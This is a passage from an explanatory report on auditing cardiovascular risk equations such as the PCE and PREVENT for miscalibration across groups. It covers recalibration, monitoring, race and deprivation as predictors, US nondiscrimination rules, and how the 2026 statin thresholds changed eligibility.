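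Recalibration also gives the same new score to everyone in a group who had the same original score. Suppose half of the people in group B who score 6% have a true risk of 4.4%, and the other half 13%. Their recalibrated score is 8.7%, which is correct on average but too high for the first half and too low for the second. Only another predictor could separate the two halves.

Recalibration also cannot correct errors in the outcome data or fully adjust for a different mix of competing deaths. Swaminathan and colleagues point out that using a separate intercept for each racial group has the same effect as adding race to the equation, so it raises the same objections.

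### Repeating the audit

A repaired score can drift out of calibration as prescribing, smoking and medical records change. The *KAISEN* method monitors a model continuously with a CUSUM (cumulative sum) chart. Such charts generally keep a running total of how far results depart from expectations and raise an alarm when the total passes a set limit. In KAISEN, an alarm triggers a new audit.

This is slower with ten-year outcomes, but each year an auditor can compare the events so far with the number expected by then. If events are spread evenly over the decade, the original scores would predict about 76 events a year among 10,000 members of group B, but about 107 would occur. That gap is too large to be chance, so the chart could detect it within a year. With 500 members, the numbers would be about 4 and 5, and detecting the difference would take around six years. For small groups, auditors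 therefore need to combine data from several health systems or wait longer.

Successful treatment also complicates monitoring. After the correction, the 2,500 people in group B whose score rose from 6% to 8.7% qualify for a statin. If they all took one and it cut their risk by 27.5%, their event rate would fall to 6.3%. The corrected score would then seem to overestimate their risk, and the original score would look almost right. An auditor who recalibrated again without allowing for statins would undo the correction and put these patients back below the treatment threshold. Each audit therefore has to make a new estimate of untreated risk and compare it with both the original and corrected scores.

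Yearly event counts by group are enough to catch large problems. The auditor should repeat the full analysis when these counts suggest a large problem, a guideline adopts a new equation or threshold, a health system changes how it records events, or statin use shifts in one group. Otherwise, every four to six years is a natural interval, because the 2013 guidelines advised doctors to reassess each patient's risk that often.

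## Changing the predictors or the thresholds

Recalibration changes a patient's predicted risk but not the predictors or the treatment threshold. Developers can also add or remove predictors, and guideline panels can move the threshold or allow treatment decisions for some patients without the score. The 2026 lipid guideline combined these changes when it replaced the PCE with PREVENT.

### Race as a predictor

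A risk equation gives each patient roughly the average risk of everyone in the development data with the same inputs. If it leaves out race, a small racial group has little influence on that average. Suppose that among patients with the same age, blood pressure and other inputs, Black patients have a 6.5% risk and everyone else has a 4.5% risk. If 13% of the patients are Black, as in PREVENT's development sample, every patient will get a score of about 4.8%. That understates Black patients' risk by 1.7 percentage points and overstates everyone else's by 0.3. The score puts all of them below the 5% statin threshold, which is incorrect only for the Black patients.

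Adding race to the equation would remove this error, and so would adding the factors that cause the difference. The case for including race is that nobody has measured all of those factors. PREVENT underestimated risk in young Black adults at Kaiser by nearly half, although it already used their blood pressure, diabetes status and kidney function. Wright and colleagues add that, among patients who qualify for a statin, Black patients are already less likely than white patients to take one. They warn that removing race could reduce prevention in the groups the change was meant to protect.

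One argument against using race as a predictor is that race is a social construct and its use in algorithms may perpetuate systemic racism, a view Wright and colleagues describe as a consensus. A race term also applies the same adjustment to everyone in a broad category, whatever their ancestry, income or experience of discrimination. If the causes of the difference in risk between groups change, the adjustment becomes wrong.

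The effect of a race term depends on what a high score leads to. In the calculator for births after a caesarean, the term steered Black and Hispanic women away from a vaginal birth they might have wanted. In a statin equation, a term that raises Black patients' scores leads to more offers of treatment.

Including race may also bring little benefit, as Coots and colleagues found for diabetes screening, unless the treatment threshold is well above the break-even risk. In the example above, if a statin cuts risk by 27.5% and is worth taking at a risk of 3% or more, leaving 1,000 of the Black patients untreated loses a net benefit equivalent to preventing about 10 events. If the break-even risk is 5%, the loss is equivalent to about 4 events.

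Yizhe Xu and colleagues at Stanford tested an equation without race in *Clinical Utility Gains from Incorporating Comorbidity and Geographic Location Information*. In the hospital's records, the equation ranked patients about as well as the PCE but had worse calibration and lower net benefit at every threshold. However, it also replaced measured blood pressure with a diagnosis of hypertension, so the comparison cannot show how much of the loss came from omitting race.

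Wright and colleagues note that QRISK, the risk score used in the United Kingdom, has included a measure of area deprivation since 2007. Its successor added self-identified ethnicity in 2008, and the current version, QRISK3, uses both.

Researchers still need records of patients' race to audit an equation that omits race. Without those records, they could not have found that PREVENT overestimates risk in Chinese adults or underestimates it in Pacific Islanders.

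### What a deprivation index can replace

The zip code measure in PREVENT's full version is the Social Deprivation Index (SDI), which can account for some of the risk that people in poor areas share, whatever their race. It can serve as a proxy for race only to the extent that racial differences in risk follow differences between neighbourhoods.

At Vanderbilt, Wright and colleagues included the index in 99.6% of the PREVENT scores they calculated. Adding it lowered predicted risk only in patients who were not Black, which narrowed the racial gap in loss of eligibility. If PREVENT already understates Black patients' risk, this kind of change leaves that error unchanged. Even with the index, Black patients had the largest relative fall in predicted risk.

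A better measure of deprivation might not close the gap either. Wright and colleagues cite an analysis of the Multi-Ethnic Study of Atherosclerosis in which adjusting for socioeconomic status reduced but did not eliminate the difference in death rates between Black and white participants.

The index also describes the area where a patient lives, so a patient who cannot afford medicine gets the same value as a wealthy neighbour in the same zip code. In *Prediction of Cardiovascular Risk Among People with HIV Using the PREVENT Equations*, Durstenfeld, McLaughlin and colleagues (2025) point out that a patient who moves house may get a different predicted risk, and therefore different advice about statins. A sudden drop in the score would be misleading, because moving cannot quickly undo years of poor diet or missed care.

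The study covered 2,853 patients with HIV in San Francisco who had complete data. About two-thirds of them lived in areas graded 8 or higher on the ten-point index, where 10 is the most deprived. Yet the full equation gave a median ASCVD risk of 3.3%, compared with 4.3% for the base version. The full version also adds two laboratory tests, which may explain the difference, but it won't always give a patient from a deprived area a higher score than the base version does.

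### Equations for particular illnesses and places

Xu and colleagues also tested whether adding illness and location to a risk equation improves treatment decisions. Using insurance claims for 3.5 million people, they retrained the PCE to predict five-year ASCVD risk. They built three versions that added chronic kidney disease, rheumatoid arthritis and the patient's location, grouped into 299 areas. The first estimated a separate adjustment for each area, the second shrank those adjustments towards the average, and the third used a machine learning method based on decision trees.

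They measured net benefit at five-year risks of 2.5%, 3.75% and 10%, half the ten-year thresholds of 5%, 7.5% and 20%. For each threshold, the table shows how many more patients per 1,000 the best revised version would correctly select for treatment, with no increase in unnecessary treatment.

| Patients | O/E before | O/E after | Gain at 2.5% | Gain at 3.75% | Gain at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
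| Everyone | 1.01 | 1.01 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Chronic kidney disease | 1.09 | 1.00 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 2.7 |
| Rheumatoid arthritis | 1.29 | 1.00 | 0.0 | 1.9 | 3.9 |

At the 10% threshold, the published text reports gains of 27 and 39 per 1,000 for the two illnesses, but the net benefit values in its results give gains of 2.7 and 3.9 per 1,000. If a statin cuts risk by 27.5%, a gain of 3.9 per 1,000 is equivalent to preventing about one event per 1,000 patients.

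In patients with rheumatoid arthritis, the original equation underpredicted the number of events by more than a fifth, but correcting it changed nothing at the lowest threshold, 2.5%. The net benefit figures imply that about 15% of these patients had an event within five years, so nearly all of them probably scored above 2.5% with either equation. The correction mattered more at 10%, which is closer to their typical risk, but under the old guideline that threshold mainly affected the dose.

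The evidence for adjusting by location is weaker. Xu and colleagues report that separate adjustments improved net benefit in 9 of the 14 smallest areas at the two higher thresholds, and conclude that revision is useful in small populations. But if each area independently had a 50% chance of improving, nine or more would improve about one time in five.

They recommend revision mainly for high-risk groups, because it makes little difference across the whole population. Their calculations treat each threshold as the break-even risk, and would understate the harm of missed treatment if the threshold were too high. PREVENT also appears to underestimate risk in rheumatoid arthritis by much more than their retrained equation did, so there is more room for improvement.

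### US law on clinical decision tools

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act prohibits discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money. A 2024 regulation applies this prohibition to "patient care decision support tools". According to *Section 1557 patient care decision support tools*, a guide by the law firm McDermott, the term covers any tool, automated or not, that supports clinical decisions. Fierce Healthcare reports that the regulator named risk prediction as one use of these tools, so a PREVENT calculator is almost certainly covered.

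Section 92.210, reproduced in AGORA's *Nondiscrimination in the use of patient care decision support tools*, bans discrimination through the use of these tools. It also gives health organisations a continuing duty to make reasonable efforts to identify tools whose inputs measure any protected characteristic, and to mitigate the risk of discrimination from each one. It does not ban race as an input. PREVENT omits race but still falls under this duty because it uses age and sex. McDermott notes that the regulator does not say how often organisations must assess a tool.

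The duty to identify tools depends on their inputs, so an equation that uses no protected characteristic could be badly miscalibrated for one group without triggering that duty. The general ban would still apply.

Section 92.210 remains in force. In October 2025, a federal court struck down parts of the 2024 regulation that concern gender identity. A June notice in the Federal Register (2026) lists those parts, does not include section 92.210 among them, and confirms that the other provisions stand. An unofficial copy of the code, CustomsMobile's *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs or Activities*, still contained the section in August 2026.

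A different rule change may matter more for audits by race. In July 2026, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) ended liability for disparate impact under its regulations for Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which covers race, colour and national origin. Disparate impact means that a policy has unequal effects, whether or not anyone intended them. LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations* (2026) describes the change as limited to Title VI.

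The section 1557 regulation requires organisations to follow the specific prohibitions in the Title VI rules, according to the eCFR, the government's online code of federal regulations. Removing a prohibition from the Title VI rules may therefore also weaken a claim under section 1557 that an equation unintentionally harms one racial group. Claims about sex, age or disability rest on other rules. HHS says it will still consider statistical disparities, along with other evidence, when it investigates intentional discrimination. An audit by group is also a practical way for a health system to document that it has made reasonable efforts.

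### Why a score and its threshold must change together

Because PREVENT-ASCVD scores are 40% to 50% lower than PCE scores, keeping the old threshold would have restricted statins to much higher-risk patients. The table shows the PCE scores that patients at each PREVENT threshold would have had.

| PREVENT-ASCVD threshold | Equivalent PCE score if PREVENT is 40% lower | Equivalent PCE score if PREVENT is 50% lower | PCE threshold before 2026 |
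|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 5.0% | 6.0% | 5% |
| 5% | 8.3% | 10.0% | 7.5% |
| 7.5% (unchanged) | 12.5% | 15.0% | 7.5% |
| 10% | 16.7% | 20.0% | 20% |

The new 5% threshold is stricter than the one it replaced, because the panel lowered the threshold by a third while scores fell by 40% to 50%. The 3% and 10% thresholds more closely match the ones they replaced.

Guideline Central's edition of the 2026 guideline gives two reasons for the new thresholds besides the lower estimates. A PREVENT score of 3% selects about as many adults for a discussion of statins as a PCE score of 5% did, and trials found a net benefit from statins at event rates of 3% and above. These reasons can conflict. If the PCE led doctors to treat too many people, selecting the same number would continue the overtreatment. Only the trial evidence gives a level of true risk at which treatment is worthwhile.

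A single conversion also cannot fit every group. These are the mean ASCVD scores of the 50,123 patients whom Wright and colleagues studied at Vanderbilt:

| Group | PCE | PREVENT | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 5.5% | 3.0% | 45% |
| Men | 10.9% | 4.7% | 57% |
| Black patients | 8.5% | 3.8% | 55% |
| White patients | 7.5% | 3.6% | 52% |

A threshold that kept the same share of women eligible would therefore be too high to do so for men.

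### Who gained and lost eligibility in 2026

The new guideline strongly recommends statins (class 1) from a PREVENT-ASCVD risk of 5% for patients whose eligibility depends on the score. A weaker class 2 recommendation begins at 3% and also includes people aged 30 to 59 whose 30-year risk is at least 10% or whose LDL cholesterol is 160 to 189 mg/dL.

In *Statin Recommendations among US Adults with the 2026 Dyslipidemia Guidelines*, Diao, Buckley and colleagues (2026) estimated the effect using a national survey of 24,199 adults aged 30 to 79. They counted everyone who already took a statin or would qualify for one. Switching to PREVENT while keeping the class 1 threshold at 7.5% removed 10.4 million adults from this total. Lowering the threshold to 5% restored 7.4 million, for a net fall of 3.0 million. Under the class 2 criteria, the total rose by 20.8 million, from 86.2 million to 107.0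 million.

| Group | Class 1 change (percentage points) | Class 2 change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | −1.6 | +11.6 |
| Women | +0.6 | +11.4 |
| Men | −4.0 | +11.7 |
| Asian | −0.9 | +11.0 |
| Black | −4.3 | +6.2 |
| Hispanic | −1.1 | +12.1 |
| White | −1.5 | +12.5 |
| Aged 40 to 49 | −2.1 | +14.8 |
| Aged 50 to 59 | −6.0 | +19.7 |
| Aged 60 to 69 | −5.0 | +3.3 |

The net fall was 3.0 million, but the fall among adults aged 40 to 75, the group the old guideline covered, was 5.3 million. A gain of 2.1 million people aged 76 to 79 offset much of this loss, because Diao and colleagues applied the PCE thresholds only up to age 75 and the PREVENT thresholds up to 79. The added age group probably explains the small increase among women. Trial evidence for statins is weaker in this age group, so the health effects of the gain and the loss do not cancel out.

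Diao and colleagues attribute the larger fall among Black adults mainly to the loss of the PCE's separate equations, which had given them higher scores. The age extension may also contribute, because a larger share of white Americans are in their late seventies.

Most of the class 2 increase comes from 30-year risk, since most adults aged 40 to 59 met the 10% criterion. The 30-year prediction is also the hardest to check, because Diao and colleagues had no 30-year outcomes and people in PREVENT's development data were followed for less than five years on average. Health systems have not settled whether to apply the class 1 or class 2 criteria, so similar patients may get different advice in different places.

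The analysis in the journal *JACC* that the American College of Cardiology reported in August 2026 gives a higher figure, nearly 25 million. It covers only adults without ASCVD who take no cholesterol-lowering drugs, and finds that the share eligible for a statin rose by 15 points, from 26% to 41%. Removing the 39.5 million people already on statins from the figures of Diao and colleagues also gives a 15-point rise, from about 33% to 48%. The *JACC* analysis applies that rise to a larger population.

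The longer forecast is also important. Among adults aged 30 to 59, 8 million had a ten-year risk of at least 3%. Another 16 million had a ten-year risk below 3% but a 30-year risk of at least 10%.

Wright and colleagues found larger differences between groups in Vanderbilt's primary care patients. They compared a PCE threshold of 7.5% with several PREVENT thresholds in the 36,430 patients who took no statin. The table shows the relative change in the number eligible:

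| Group | PREVENT at 7.5% | PREVENT at 3% |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | −78.2% | +27.5% |
| Women | −82.6% | +53.7% |
| Black patients | −81.2% | −4.7% |
| Aged 40 to 49 | −97.8% | −11.5% |

At the 3% threshold, eligibility rose by 32.7% among white patients and 5.0% among men. With the same equation, women's eligibility fell more than average at one threshold and rose more than average at the other. Much of the change in eligibility depends on how many people are close to the threshold.

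These changes are larger than the national ones partly because Wright and colleagues left out people already on statins and those who qualify without a score. They also compared the old threshold for a strong recommendation with the new threshold for a weak one, and did not include the 30-year criterion. The 11.5% fall they found among patients in their forties is therefore compatible with the large class 2 gain that Diao and colleagues found at that age.

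### Why a change in eligibility is not evidence of miscalibration

None of these three studies compared predictions with observed heart attacks and strokes, so a fall in eligibility could mean that the old equation overestimated risk, that the new one underestimates it, or both.

Suppose everyone in two invented groups, E and F, has a PCE score of 8%, but the true risk is 6% in group E and 4% in group F. The threshold was 7.5% on the PCE and is now 5%. The table compares two possible replacements for the PCE.

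| Replacement equation | Score in E | Score in F | Who loses eligibility? | Miscalibrated? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 6% | 4% | Everyone in F | In neither group |
| Inaccurate | 4% | 4% | Everyone in both groups | In E |

The accurate equation produces the more unequal change. An auditor who judged the equations by eligibility would prefer the inaccurate one.

In the San Francisco study, PREVENT lowered predicted risk more in Black patients than in others, but nearly equal shares of the Black and white patients who qualified for a strong statin recommendation under the PCE no longer did (56.8% and 56.9%). Durstenfeld and colleagues had no data on cardiovascular events and say they cannot tell which equation is better calibrated. Diao and colleagues found no meaningful variation in eligibility changes by income, education or insurance, but this does not rule out the poor calibration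 that researchers at Duke found in Medicaid patients.

Among Black adults, the loss of eligibility probably has both causes. Some of it corrects an old error, because the PCE overestimated risk in every racial group in recent Kaiser data. Some is probably a new error, because PREVENT underestimates risk in several groups of Black patients. The share of adults who took or qualified for a statin at the class 1 threshold fell from 47.7% to 43.5% among Black adults and from 44.6% to 43.1% among white adults. Nearly equal shares would be a poor target if Black adults have more heart attacks and strokes at the same age.

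Eligibility studies are still useful for deciding which patient groups to audit. They identify groups in which many patients have moved to the other side of the treatment threshold, where an error in the new equation would affect the most people.

### Separate thresholds by group

A guideline panel could give each group its own threshold instead of correcting the score. At Kaiser, PREVENT's ratio of predicted to observed ASCVD risk in Asian adults was 1.27 on average. If the ratio were the same at every score, their true risk would reach 5% at a score of 6.4%. Starting statins at that score would produce the same decisions as recalibrating and keeping the 5% threshold.

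Recalibration is usually the better choice because it also corrects the number that the doctor gives the patient. With a separate threshold, an Asian patient would still hear that their risk was 6.4%. Each group would also need its own cut-off for each treatment decision, so five groups and the three statin thresholds would require 15 cut-offs, each with its own margin of error. A patient who belonged to several groups could have conflicting cut-offs.

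Separate thresholds make more sense when the treatment benefits one group more, such as people with high LDL cholesterol. The 2026 guideline already distinguishes patients by age because of the expected benefit over a lifetime, not because of an error in the equation. A 45-year-old with a ten-year risk of 2% may qualify for a statin because of a high 30-year risk, but a 65-year-old with the same ten-year risk would not.

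Panels could also choose thresholds that give every group the same share of people treated or the same error rates. This would treat patients with equal risk and expected benefit differently, so it has the same weakness as equalised odds.

Setting thresholds by race carries an additional legal risk in the United States. LeadingAge reports that HHS has removed a provision that let organisations give special consideration to race to reach underserved groups. A hospital that set a lower threshold for Black patients would be intentionally distinguishing by race, which HHS says it will continue to investigate. Recalibrating separately for each race could face the same objection, even if the only purpose was accuracy.

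### Rules that bypass the score

A guideline can avoid calibration error for some patients by not using the score, as the 2026 guideline does for people with diabetes, moderate to severe chronic kidney disease or HIV.

HIV is the clearest example of why this can help. People with HIV have 1.5 to 2 times the cardiovascular risk of people without it, and earlier studies found that the PCE underestimated their risk. PREVENT gives even lower estimates. In San Francisco, 67.3% of patients scored at least 5% on the PCE, compared with 28.6% on the full version of PREVENT. At the time, a US government panel strongly recommended statins for people with HIV who scored 5% or higher, and favoured them less strongly for those below 5%. Switching from the PCE to PREVENT would have left 58% fewer patients with a strong recommendation.

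A rule that bypasses the score is reasonable if most people in the group would benefit from treatment. The middle half of the San Francisco patients had PREVENT scores between 1.9% and 5.4%. If PREVENT misses all of the extra risk from HIV, a score of 1.9% corresponds to a true risk of about 2.8% to 3.8%. About three-quarters of the San Francisco patients would then be near or above the 3% break-even risk implied by the guideline panel's figures. REPRIEVE, a randomised trial in people with HIV at low to intermediate risk, also supports treating them. If the break-even risk is instead 13.8%, as one model estimated, the rule would need to be much narrower.

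Bypassing the score for patients with chronic kidney disease probably leads to mostly the same decisions as an accurate score would, because their event rate in the insurance claims was far above any threshold for starting a statin. Patients with rheumatoid arthritis also had a high event rate in those data, and PREVENT substantially underestimates it. A similar rule is therefore plausible for them, although US guidelines have treated rheumatoid arthritis as a risk-enhancing factor to weigh alongside the score.

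Bypass rules also have drawbacks. They include some people whose risk is too low to justify treatment, and they create a new threshold in the definition of the illness. Under the criteria that Diao and colleagues used, a patient with a kidney filtration rate of 59 qualified for a statin, while one with a rate of 60 still needed a high enough score. The rules also help only people with a diagnosis. Among the 872 San Francisco patients with incomplete data, 664 had no kidney function result, so a doctor could not have identified kidney disease from their records. If one group gets fewer tests, its members are less likely to benefit from the rules.

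These rules complicate comparisons between guidelines. Diao and colleagues applied the same exemptions before and after 2026, but the earlier guidelines treated chronic kidney disease as a risk-enhancing factor. The study's estimates therefore leave out anyone who became eligible only because of the new exemption for chronic kidney disease.

An auditor should measure threshold calibration error only in people whose treatment depends on the score. Suppose that, among people with a score of 5%, 30% of one group and 10% of another have diabetes. Suppose also that the score is accurate for those without diabetes but understates risk by 3 percentage points for those with it. An analysis of everyone with that score would find that it understates risk by 0.9 points in the first group and 0.3 in the second. The difference would come entirely from the patients with diabetes, who qualify for a statin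 at any score.
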